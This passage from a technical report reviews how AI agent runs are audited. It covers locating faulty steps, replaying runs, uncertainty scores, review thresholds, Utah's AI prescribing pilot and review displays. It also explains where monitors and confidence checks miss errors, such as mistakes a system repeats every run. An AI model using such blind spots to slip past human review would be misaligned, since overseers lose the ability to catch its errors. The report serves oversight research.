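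How often a model finds the faulty step also depends on the kind of error. In AgentHallu, Gemini 2.5 Pro located 64.4% of reasoning errors, 45.1% of retrieval errors and 14.6% of tool-use errors. Five commercial models averaged 11.6% on tool-use errors, a figure the paper's introduction wrongly gives as Gemini's own score. A reader can often spot bad reasoning from the text alone, but has to know what the outside system contained at the time to spot a missing or wrong tool call.

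Showing the model the trace one step at a time and stopping at the first error raised GPT-5's accuracy on AgentHallu from 32.7% to 42.7%, but more than tripled the amount of text the model had to read. Presenting the trace as someone else's work may also help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models became far more likely to correct a wrong claim when the same words were labeled as coming from a user, a tool or a memory instead of the model's own thought.

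These scores probably understate how well models would do on ordinary runs. Liu and colleagues dropped every AgentHallu run on which four models fully agreed, which removed the easy cases. Their annotators also agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time before discussing it, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones are likely to score higher. Even so, a reviewer should treat the step a model names as the first place to look.

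### Replaying the run with one step corrected

Replay tests the cause directly. Zhang and colleagues used it to label failed runs automatically:

1. An analysing model receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution.
2. It proposes the smallest correction to the first step that would fix that step without giving away the answer.
3. The system redoes every later step.
4. If the new answer is right, the corrected step counts as decisive and the search ends. Otherwise, the analysing model moves on to the next step.

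The researchers also damaged single steps in successful runs. If a run then failed, they knew the damaged step was the cause. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which they used to train AgenTracer-8B. When they passed its diagnoses back to other agent systems, those systems' results improved by 4.8% to 14.2%.

The procedure can blame a harmless step if a rerun gets the right answer by luck. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of answering correctly whenever it reruns from one of its first three steps, with or without a correction. If the procedure tries each of these steps once, it has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of blaming one of them before it reaches the fourth. Comparing several reruns with the correction to several without it would show whether the correction made a difference.

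*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes this approach. It reruns a step many times and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. It can also use Shapley values to divide the blame between faults that interact, as the outdated creatinine and the misread threshold did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that they have so far validated it only on two artificial examples whose true causes were known.

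A replay can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states partway through runs in a test environment where tools failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed set of actions and no language model. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed in the copies than in the original. Saving that position removed every difference. The final outcomes matched throughout, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the problem. Before testing a correction, an engineer should therefore replay the run unchanged and compare it with the original step by step.

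Testing every step of a ten-step run with ten corrected and ten uncorrected reruns each would take 200 reruns. If a model first reads the trace and narrows the search to three steps, 60 are enough. If the decisive step is not among those three, none of the corrections will fix the answer, and the engineer will know to keep looking.

### Right answers with errors behind them

All of these methods look for the cause of a wrong answer. A run that ends in the right answer has no decisive step, but it can still contain mistakes. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in legal work, using a benchmark of 3,414 questions from 17 areas of Chinese law. Of these, 1,872 have a fixed answer, and the rest call for written analysis or advice.

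The researchers sorted errors into 27 types in two layers. The first layer covers the law, including court procedure, and the second covers how the system worked.

| Layer | Family | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Authority | 4 | Citing Article 1300 of a code that has 1,260 articles |
| Law | Doctrine | 6 | Omitting an exception that decides the case |
| Law | Court procedure | 5 | Giving the general limitation period as two years instead of three |
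| Law | Application to the facts | 4 | Treating an agent as the principal |
| System's procedure | Planning and reasoning | 5 | Choosing a criminal charge before reading all the facts |
| System's procedure | Memory | 1 | Misremembering a sum from earlier in the run |
| System's procedure | Tool use | 2 | Reading a case date of 2018 as 2008 |

The study covered 18 configurations. Fifteen paired each of three controlling programs with each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three were different sizes of LRAS, a model trained for legal research. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a checklist of possible legal errors, and legal experts corrected it. A judge model then read the whole run and marked which errors occurred and where.

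Even the best configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a ReAct program, made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs. Among runs that gave the correct answer to an objective question, an average of 68% contained at least one error about the law, and 37% contained at least one error in the system's procedure.

The rate of legal errors varied little, from 61% to 78%. The rate of procedural errors ranged from 7% to 85%, depending on both the model and the controlling program. GPT-5.4 with ReAct had a procedural error rate of 8%, while a small Qwen model with LawThinker, a program designed for legal work, had a rate of 85%. A firm that changes its controlling program might therefore see far fewer procedural errors but about as many legal ones.

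Errors also came in groups. Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal appeared together 2.82 times as often as they would by chance. A reviewer who finds a wrong deadline should therefore check the advice on appeals next.

### How much weight the 68% can bear

The way the researchers chose the questions probably raised this figure. They gave each candidate objective question to six older or smaller models, four times each, and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. On such hard questions, lucky guesses make up a larger share of the correct answers. Suppose each question has four options and a system guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it knows 80% of the answers, guesses account for about 6% of its correct ones. If it knows only 10%, they account for about 69%. So on routine questions, far fewer correct answers might rest on wrong reasoning.

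The judge is another source of doubt. It agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of decisions, while the experts agreed with each other on 95.1%. The published figures do not separate false alarms from missed errors, and false alarms add up because a single flag counts against a run. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the error types that did not occur, and 15 types applied to a question, it would flag about 54% of flawless runs (1 − 0.95¹⁵). It is also unsafe to conclude from the 68% and 37% that systems are worse at law than at procedure, because the legal layer has 19 error types and the procedural layer only eight, which gives the legal layer more chances for a false alarm.

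The benchmark also lacks mistakes that matter in common-law countries, such as confusing a decision that binds the court with one that is only persuasive, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The study is good evidence that an unsound run can still produce a correct answer, but the 68% should not be used as an error rate for an American or British law firm.

### When the reasons matter

Whether a system's wrong reasons matter to a court depends on whether they reach the filing. A brief may correctly state that a claim is still in time but cite a provision that does not exist. The judge may agree with the conclusion and still sanction the lawyer. If the bad citation appears only in the trace, and the lawyer has found and read proper authority for every point in the brief, the court has no reason to care how the system reached its conclusion.

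A wrong intermediate result matters whenever someone may use it again, even if the patient's immediate treatment is right. Suppose this week's creatinine is 1.2 instead of 1.5. The man's true clearance is then about 42, and the full dose is right even though the system used last year's value. But the answer still gives his clearance as 50. If another doctor uses that figure to prescribe a second drug, whose label calls for a lower dose when clearance is below 45, the man will get too much of it.

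An auditor should usually count these runs as failures, because an audit is meant to predict how the system will behave in other cases. Suppose the system uses an outdated creatinine result in 20 of 100 runs, but this changes the dose in only five. An audit that checks only doses will report a 5% error rate. If the hospital uses the system on a ward where patients' kidney function changes from day to day, many more outdated results will lead to wrong doses. A lender's auditor has another reason to check how the system reached correct decisions, since a refusal letter must give the real reasons even when the refusal was justified.

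## Estimating how likely a run is to be wrong and deciding which runs need review

A hospital that asks an AI system thousands of dosing questions a month cannot have a doctor audit every run. It needs an estimate of how likely each run is to be wrong, so that doctors can check the doubtful ones. It can get this estimate from the model itself or from other software that calculates it from the run. Most of these estimates depend on how much the system's output varies, so they miss errors that the system makes the same way every time.

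### Sources of uncertainty

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, distinguish five sources of uncertainty, which call for different responses.

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | The doctor asks for "the dose" of a drug that has one dose for treating an infection and another for preventing it | Ask which one the doctor means |
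| Missing knowledge | The drug came onto the market after the model's training ended | Look it up, or pass the question to a person |
| Unreliable tool or data source | The record search returns only some of the blood tests | Repeat the search or check another source |
| Error carried forward | The clearance of 50 rests on last year's creatinine | Go back to the faulty step and redo the rest |
| Systems copying each other | A second model approves the dose because the first one stated it confidently | Weigh the opinions separately and keep any disagreement on record |

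A confidence score of 70% could come from an ambiguous question from a doctor, a laboratory system that sometimes times out, or one that leaves out this week's results every time, so the score alone doesn't show what to do next. Repeating the search helps with the timeouts but not with the missing results. It also won't resolve the ambiguous question, because no document records what the doctor meant.

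### Three ways to get a confidence score

The method that needs the least computation is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the resulting confidence score has no theoretical basis. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that the score also becomes inflated and less reliable as noisy results fill the model's input during a run.

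Software can also calculate a score from the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text it wrote. This takes almost no extra computation, but many suppliers don't reveal the probabilities, and in a long answer they partly reflect choices of wording.

The remaining method is to run the system several times and compare the answers. If seven of ten runs recommend the full dose, the agreement is 70%. The software should group answers by meaning, since "half the usual dose" and "reduce the dose by 50%" are the same advice. Researchers often measure the spread with entropy:

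H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer. The entropy is 0 if all ten runs agree, about 0.47 bits if they split nine to one, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers. The main drawback is that ten runs cost ten times as much as one.

Checking agreement also fails to catch errors that all the runs share. If the record search always returns last year's creatinine, all ten runs will recommend the full dose, and agreement will be 100% even though the answer is wrong.

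Oh and colleagues tested stated confidence and two scores based on text probabilities on simulated customer-service tasks. They evaluated each with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a worse score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across two models and two kinds of task, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. They did not test methods based on repeated answers, which they consider too expensive for long runs.

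### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. In symbols, for every score p,

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p

Measuring calibration requires runs whose correct answers are known. The usual method is to group the runs by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the average, called the expected calibration error, is 5 points.

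A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing what to review. A system that is right 98% of the time could attach "98%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated. The hospital also needs wrong runs to score lower than right ones, and AUROC measures how well the score separates the two. The Brier score, another common measure, reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

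### Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the run

It is tempting to multiply the confidence scores of the steps. Suppose the dosing run succeeds only if all four steps succeed, and each step is right 95% of the time. If the errors are unrelated, the run succeeds with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. But if the errors always fall in the same runs, only 5% of runs fail. If they never fall in the same run, each step spoils a different 5%, and 20% of runs fail. The range widens quickly as runs get longer:

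| Steps, each right 95% of the time | Errors never coincide | Errors unrelated | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With both rates at 95%, this becomes 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore raises the probability of success from about 90% to 93%. With more than two steps, even the correlations between every pair aren't enough to fix the answer.

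Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that multiplying the confidence in each step can give the wrong probability for the whole run, even when each step is well calibrated. In their example, both steps of a run succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

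Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability that the whole run succeeds if each one is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. Four such probabilities of 95% give 81%. These probabilities are hard to estimate for late steps because fewer test runs get that far without an error. If 1,000 test runs each have a 5% chance of going wrong at each step, only about 377 are still free of errors when they reach step 20.

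Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct step. In the dosing run, the calculator did its arithmetic correctly on an outdated value. The step succeeded at its own task, but it failed if a correct step must leave the run able to reach the right dose without a correction. Nobody can apply that second standard without knowing the right dose. The range of 80% to 95% also no longer applies if the system can detect and correct its mistakes, because a run can then succeed even though one of its steps failed.

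In practice, errors seem to cluster. Lin and colleagues found this for both models they tested on a text-based game of household tasks, where multiplying the steps' success rates understated how often runs were still on track after the first few steps. But in chains of linked questions, only one of four conditions showed a correlation, and it was barely distinguishable from zero. Since clustering makes the multiplied figure too low, a system whose multiplied confidence is far too high probably had inflated scores for individual steps.

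Lin and colleagues also tested whether systems' stated confidence was useful partway through a run. In three experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The step number may be informative because a run that has gone on for a long time is often going wrong. Averaging scores across all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only in late steps. A buyer should therefore ask for calibration results at different points in a run, along with the number of runs that reached each point.

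### Measuring inherited uncertainty

Some methods try to follow uncertainty from one step to the next. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. For the decision yₜ at step t,

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The H on the right is the entropy that remains when the earlier decisions are known. I is the inherited part, which is how much knowing those decisions reduces the uncertainty.

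Suppose the search returns last year's creatinine in half of the runs and this week's in the other half, and the creatinine value fully determines the dose. The final step then adds no uncertainty, but the runs still split evenly between a full dose and a half dose. That split is 1 bit of entropy, and all of it comes from the search. A method that examined only the final step would report complete certainty.

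Calculating a run's uncertainty exactly would require exploring every path the run could take, so UProp samples ten runs instead. At each step, it draws ten possible decisions and continues with one of them. The more the alternatives differ from the decision taken, the more uncertainty carries over to later steps. UProp adds this carried-over uncertainty to the uncertainty of each step itself, then adjusts the total for the length of the run. A four-step question takes about 400 sampled decisions.

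On computer-administration tasks, UProp's AUROC averaged 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler method. On questions that the models answered by searching Wikipedia, it averaged 0.628, compared with 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part lowered AUROC on the administration tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points, so that part does help. But at an AUROC of 0.628, UProp still ranks a failed run and a successful one in the wrong order more than a third of the time. It also requires the model's text probabilities, and it would not flag a system that chose last year's creatinine every time.

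Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, add the uncertainty of the tool to that of the language model:

total uncertainty ≈ H(answer | tool result) + H(tool result)

The tool has to report its own uncertainty, as a diagnostic program does when it gives a 70% probability of disease. The method adds the tool's entropy to the entropy of ten sampled final answers. This shortcut assumes that the answer follows almost directly from the tool's result and that the user's question contains everything needed to call the tool.

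Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the method on 120 questions about iris flowers and 120 about diabetes, using a simulated classifier that guessed at random for half of the cases. For Llama-3-8B on the flower questions, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.806 for the tool's entropy alone and 0.615 for the answer's entropy alone. The gains were smaller when the models answered from retrieved passages, and for one of the three models the combined score (0.668) was worse than a simple entropy of the answer (0.711). They expect the shortcut to weaken over several rounds of tool calls.

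The shortcut would not help in the dosing case. The calculator always returns 50 for the same inputs, so its entropy is zero. The uncertainty is about which creatinine value the model should send in the tool call, and the shortcut leaves that out.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, deal with groups of models that pass messages to each other. Their method needs two numbers: u, the chance that a model makes an error of its own, and α, how far it accepts each message it receives. The models report α themselves, and u comes from stated confidence or text probabilities. If r is the total chance of error in each incoming message, the chance of error in the new message is

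1 − (1 − u) × Π(1 − αr)

The product runs over all incoming messages. In one example, three models worked out how many hours each of four painters had worked. Two of them wrongly divided the hours by four, and the third got the right answer. A fourth model, the summariser, sided with the majority:

| Incoming message | Chance of error (r) | Acceptance (α) | 1 − αr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.820 |
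| Science model (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.730 |
| Programming model (right) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.985 |

The summariser estimated its own chance of error at 0.10. Including the inherited risk raises this to 1 − 0.90 × 0.820 × 0.730 × 0.985 = 0.469.

The rule assumes that errors in the incoming messages are unrelated, but the two wrong models had made the same mistake. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, the risk would be about 0.35. In a chain where each model fully accepts the previous message, the rule gives the same result as multiplying together each step's chance of being correct. For example, four steps with a 5% chance of error each have a total risk of 19%. PropUQ-MAS therefore accounts for models copying each other's errors, but not for the tendency of similar models to fail on the same questions.

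In tests on small open models, the method improved most results but made a few worse. With Qwen3-8B answering medical exam questions in a chain of models, it raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.600 to 0.791. Models copied wrong incoming answers more often when they reported higher acceptance, repeating 5% of them at the lowest score and 97% at the highest. But setting every acceptance score to 1 lowered the AUROC only from 0.791 to 0.785, so most of the gain came from carrying the risk forward rather than from varying the acceptance scores.

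### Checking each step against clinical guidelines

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, bring in knowledge from outside the run. Their method, GLEAN, takes a finished diagnostic run and up to three clinical guidelines relevant to the diagnosis. It then works as follows:

1. A judge model reads each step and answers yes or no to whether it follows the guideline. The method uses the probability of "yes", s.
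2. Software converts each s to log-odds and adds them up, giving earlier steps less weight: S = Σ 0.5^(T−t) × log(sₜ / (1 − sₜ)), where T is the number of steps.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 100 runs with known outcomes, converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.
4. If that probability is too close to 50%, the method adds another guideline and checks whether the run fits the guidelines for competing diagnoses just as well.

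The researchers tested GLEAN on hospital records of three abdominal diseases. With Qwen3-30B as both the diagnosing model and the judge, it beat agreement between 16 repeated runs:

| Disease | AUROC, repeated runs | AUROC, GLEAN | Wrong in the more trusted half, repeated runs | Wrong in the more trusted half, GLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.91 | 0.99 | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| Cholecystitis | 0.85 | 0.96 | 14.4% | 4.8% |
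| Pancreatitis | 0.82 | 0.91 | 37.3% | 28.3% |

The 28.3% for pancreatitis is high for such a good AUROC. Well over half of the pancreatitis diagnoses were probably wrong, in which case even a perfect ranking would leave some wrong ones in the more trusted half.

In a simpler version with a smaller model, replacing the guideline with an empty placeholder reduced AUROC from 0.86 to 0.63. Fitting the statistical model barely changed AUROC but cut the calibration error from 22 points to 4.

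A hospital would have to adjust GLEAN's probabilities, because half of the test runs were wrong. If a hospital's system is right 95% of the time, and its right and wrong runs otherwise resemble those in the test, the odds of a correct answer are 19 times higher than in the test. A run that GLEAN scores at 50% would then be about 95% likely to be right.

GLEAN could catch the dosing error, even if the system made the same mistake in every run, provided a guideline called for a recent kidney test and the judge could see the date. But the first of four steps counts only one-eighth as much as the last, so an error in the first search has little effect on the total. If the judge gave the search a score of 0.1 and every later step 0.9, the total would be 3.6, compared with 4.1 for a run with no faults. This weighting suits diagnosis, where early steps have little information to go on, but not dosing,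 where an error in the first search can decide the answer.

### Choosing a threshold for review

With a calibrated score, deciding what to review is partly a matter of cost. If q is the probability that an answer is wrong, C the cost of reviewing it and L the cost of letting a wrong answer through, a review is worthwhile when

q > C / L

If a review costs $20 of a doctor's time and a wrong dose costs $2,000 on average, doctors should review any answer that is more than 1% likely to be wrong, assuming they catch every error. If they catch only half of the errors, a review is worth half as much and the threshold rises to 2%.

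A lower threshold catches more errors, but each one takes more work to find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are wrong:

| Threshold | Runs reviewed | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 100 | 10 | 10 of 900 (1.1%) |
| Lower | 300 | 16 | 4 of 700 (0.6%) |

The first 100 reviews find one error for every ten runs. The next 200 find one for every 33.

The threshold for review should vary with the action. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. Both runs could have the same probability of error. The decision to review should depend on how much stepping in now would improve the expected outcome, compared with letting the run continue. If a dosing system only drafts advice, an expert can review it at the end of the run, but if the system places orders, the expert needs to review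 them before they are placed.

Conformal prediction appears to offer a firmer guarantee, because it returns a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. An engineer might take 99 past runs with known answers, score how poorly each right answer fits the system's output, and find the 90th lowest score. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than that. If the set contains only "full dose", the advice goes through, but if it also contains "half dose", a doctor decides.

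The guarantee holds only if the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Steps within a run don't meet this condition, because each depends on what came before. A threshold set on ordinary calculator calls may fail for calls that follow a bad search. Treating each whole run as one case avoids this problem, as long as new runs resemble the old ones. They may not if the model is updated or a ward has sicker patients. Even when the guarantee holds, the 90% is an average across patients. It could be 50% for the one patient in nine with kidney failure and 95% for the rest.

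### Holding back when the right authority is missing

Legal research systems need the option of giving no answer when the right holding is missing. In Demir's October 2026 test of missing holdings, requiring a decision model to agree with Gemini 3.8 Flash cut wrong citations from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%. But unnecessary reviews, in which a case went to a person even though the right holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

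Demir scores each arrangement as k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews, where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Per 100 passages, the scores are:

| k | Gemini alone | Gemini with a decision model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

Requiring agreement is better once k exceeds about 1.1, as it would at almost any law firm. At k = 10, for most of the model pairs Demir tested, the best arrangement sent more than half of the passages to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

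The 12.7% understates the workload because it leaves out passages where the right holding really was missing, which made up about 31% of the test. At most 9.4 of those 31 percentage points ended in a wrong citation, so at least another 22% of passages left the lawyer without an accepted citation. In total, someone would have to look for authority for at least a third of the passages. The share would be smaller in work where the right authority is missing less often.

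A decision model's threshold for choosing "none of these" is also adjustable, because the model returns a probability for that option. Without adjustment, one such model, pplx-decider, chose "none" for only 1.8% of passages whose correct holding was on the list, but it picked a wrong holding for 56.5% of passages whose correct holding was missing. With its threshold set to choose "none" as often as Gemini did when the correct holding was listed (4.2%), it recognised 57.7% of the cases where the holding was missing, compared with Gemini's 62.2%. Its main advantages over Gemini are the adjustable threshold and a much lower price.

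Firms that can't send client material to an outside service may be able to run such a check themselves. Demir trained a small open model for about 90 minutes on the probabilities from Jev, the most cautious decision model, without giving it the correct answers. The trained model was about as accurate as Jev, with a calibration error of 2.5 points to Jev's 5.6. It also picked wrong holdings about as often as Jev, so a firm would need to test the model on its own cases.

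### Tiers of review in healthcare

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) imitates the way hospitals pass difficult cases from nurses to physicians to specialists. It uses language models that play medical roles on up to three tiers. Each model reports a risk level, its confidence in that assessment, its reasons, and whether the case should go to a higher tier. One request is enough to start an escalation, but the next tier can refuse the case and send it back with comments. A final model reads the whole exchange and writes the overall assessment.

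With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system got 62.0% of medical triage cases right, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. Removing the lowest tier hurt performance the most, and stronger models helped more there than in the top tier, probably because a case that the lowest tier clears may never reach a higher one.

Requests for a human often came when the models' confidence was high. When it was above 0.90, most requests concerned cases the models rated as high or critical risk. The confidence refers to the risk rating, so 95% confidence that a case is critical is a good reason to call a doctor. Calling a person only when confidence is low would miss such cases.

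In a separate study, adding clinicians' feedback raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, which still left two in five cases wrong. Models assigned different job roles may also make the same mistakes.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a scheme that reduces physician review as the number of patients grows. Nolla Health announced on 5 October that the state had authorised it to have an AI system write initial acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a sample each week.

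The agreement between Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the company runs for 12 months from the launch (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It states that Utah is relaxing certain rules and does not endorse the technology. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under any law that the agreement doesn't waive.

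The first stage protects patients directly, because the physician can stop a wrong prescription. It is weaker as a test of the system. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, the chance that 100 reviewed cases include at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

There is therefore a 37% chance that the first 100 patients produce a clean record. Rarer errors are harder still to find:

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 cases | In 500 cases |
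|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

These figures assume one prescription per patient, unrelated errors, and a physician who catches every error. If the physician catches 70% of them, the 63% falls to about 50%. A clean record from 100 patients doesn't rule out a fairly high error rate, since about one such record in 20 would be clean even if 3% of prescriptions were wrong. If the errors all involve an uncommon allergy, the first 100 patients may not include anyone who has it.

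This may be an acceptable risk for an acne cream. The same schedule would be hard to defend for the kidney-dependent drug in the dosing case, where one wrong dose could do serious harm.

The weekly checks reveal more when the sample is larger. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a week, 1% of them wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. Each week the sample has an 18% chance of including an error, so the first one will appear after about five and a half weeks on average. By then the system will have written about 22 wrong prescriptions.

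Choosing the 20 least certain prescriptions might find errors sooner, but nobody would check the confident ones, so consistent mistakes there would go unnoticed. A hospital can review the least certain runs and also a random sample of the rest. Suppose doctors review all 100 low-confidence runs out of 1,000 and find ten errors, then check a random 90 of the other 900 and find one. That suggests about ten errors among the 900, so the overall error rate is roughly 2%, and about half of the errors are in runs with higher confidence scores. An estimate based on one error is very rough, but without the random sample the hospital would have no estimate for those runs.

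## Showing a run to an expert, and whether it helps them catch errors

A doctor who opens a doubtful run may have only a few minutes to find what is wrong. Developers have built several displays for this purpose, and some help people find mistakes in written reasoning. The results are less reassuring for doctors who check an answer against its citations, because a citation that looks convincing can lead them to abandon a correct opinion.

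### Four designs

| Design | What the reviewer does | In the dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| Claims linked to passages | Clicks a sentence in the answer and reads the passage behind it | Clicking "clearance is 50" opens the creatinine result and its date |
| Step-by-step view | Moves through the run one step at a time, with each value in its own colour | The 1.0 has the same colour in the search result and in the calculator's inputs |
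| Graph or timeline | Follows the lines between steps, or scans the steps in order and opens the ones that matter | A line runs from last year's result to the calculator and on to the dose |
| Editable run | Changes a value and has software redo the later steps | Typing 1.5 over the 1.0 turns the full dose into the half dose |

Linked claims work well for a reviewer who wants to check whether the evidence supports each claim. The other designs are better for following one value through a run, although a graph of several hundred steps can be as hard to read as the log. Editing lets a doctor see whether a doubtful value affects the answer. It works reliably only if software calculates the later steps from the edited value, since models often fail to follow corrections to their own written reasoning.

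None of the four designs can show this week's creatinine of 1.5 if the search missed it.

### What the doctor should see first

For the dosing question, the first screen should show the conflict between the two blood tests and what each one means for the dose:

| | Creatinine | Clearance | Dose under the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the answer | 1.0 mg/dL, last year | 50 mL/min | Full |
| Newest on record | 1.5 mg/dL, this week | 33 mL/min | Half |

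Below this, the screen needs to show the label's threshold of 40 mL/min, with a link to the paragraph it comes from, and the man's weight, with the date it was measured. The list of tool calls, the calculator's working and the model's stated reasoning can be hidden until the reviewer clicks to see them. So can the confidence score, which may be high if the system makes the same mistake every time.

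The second row can't come from the run if the search missed the new result. A separate program has to look up the latest value in the laboratory system whenever an answer depends on a blood test. If it finds nothing newer, the screen should show that, for example "No creatinine since last year in this hospital's records". The doctor can then ask whether the man has had a test elsewhere.

### Do the displays help?

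Three studies compared displays like these with simpler ones. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested step-by-step views and a graph. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested a timeline and a view made of expandable blocks. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested linked claims.

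| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Finding errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 undergraduates | Find planted errors in school maths solutions | Three interactive displays against plain text | Better | No significant difference |
| Felder and colleagues | 18 people from a university mailing list | Answer questions about a model's reasoning | Two visual displays against plain text | No better | No significant difference |
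| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 26 NASA researchers | Edit a model's drafts about four papers on Mars missions | Linked claims against ordinary source links | Not measured | Guideline of 20 minutes per task |

Only the NASA researchers were professionals doing something close to their own work, and their study excluded anyone who knew the four papers well. The model under review did not search for documents or call tools in any of the three studies.

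The maths study gives the best evidence that a display can help people find errors. Each participant checked ten solutions, nine of which contained an error. Participants identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text, 79.3% with a coloured step-by-step view, 80.1% with a layout like computer code, and 85.2% with a graph. They spent about a minute on each solution whatever the display. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three interactive displays. All three also included a summary of the problem and colour-coded values, so the experiment doesn't show which feature helped.

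Zhou and colleagues also report that participants correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with the graph. Finding the faulty step is a better measure, because someone who marked all ten solutions wrong without reading them would have scored 90%. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, fault-finding and time, which is probably a copying error. Its separate comparisons of plain text with each display still favour the displays on accuracy and fault-finding.

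The text shown to participants contained every planted error. In the dosing run, each step looks reasonable given its inputs, so a graph would help only if it showed the date of the blood test.

ReTrace uses a second model to divide a long piece of stated reasoning into phases and summarise each one. The reader sees the summaries first and can click through to the original text. Participants described the model's strategy better with either of its two visual displays, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text. One of these, the block view, also lowered their reported workload. All but one participant preferred a visual display.

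They were no better at telling whether the model's answer was right with the blocks or the timeline than with plain text. Seventeen of the 18 judged this correctly with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The questions were easy, which left little room for improvement, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit on harder ones. But a hospital that asked its doctors only which display they preferred wouldn't find out how many errors they caught.

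### PaperTrail: less trust, the same behaviour

PaperTrail splits both the model's answer and the source papers into claims and matches them up. It shows matched claims in teal and, in red, relevant claims that the answer left out. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. Few other displays point out omissions. The red list can be incomplete, because the software that extracts the claims recovered 62% of the reference claims in one test and 88% in another.

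The researchers edited one draft of about 300 words with PaperTrail and another with ordinary links to source text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how far they relied on each draft by how little of it they changed:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced / words in the longer version)

The count leaves out common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the participant left the draft alone.

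| | Ordinary links | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

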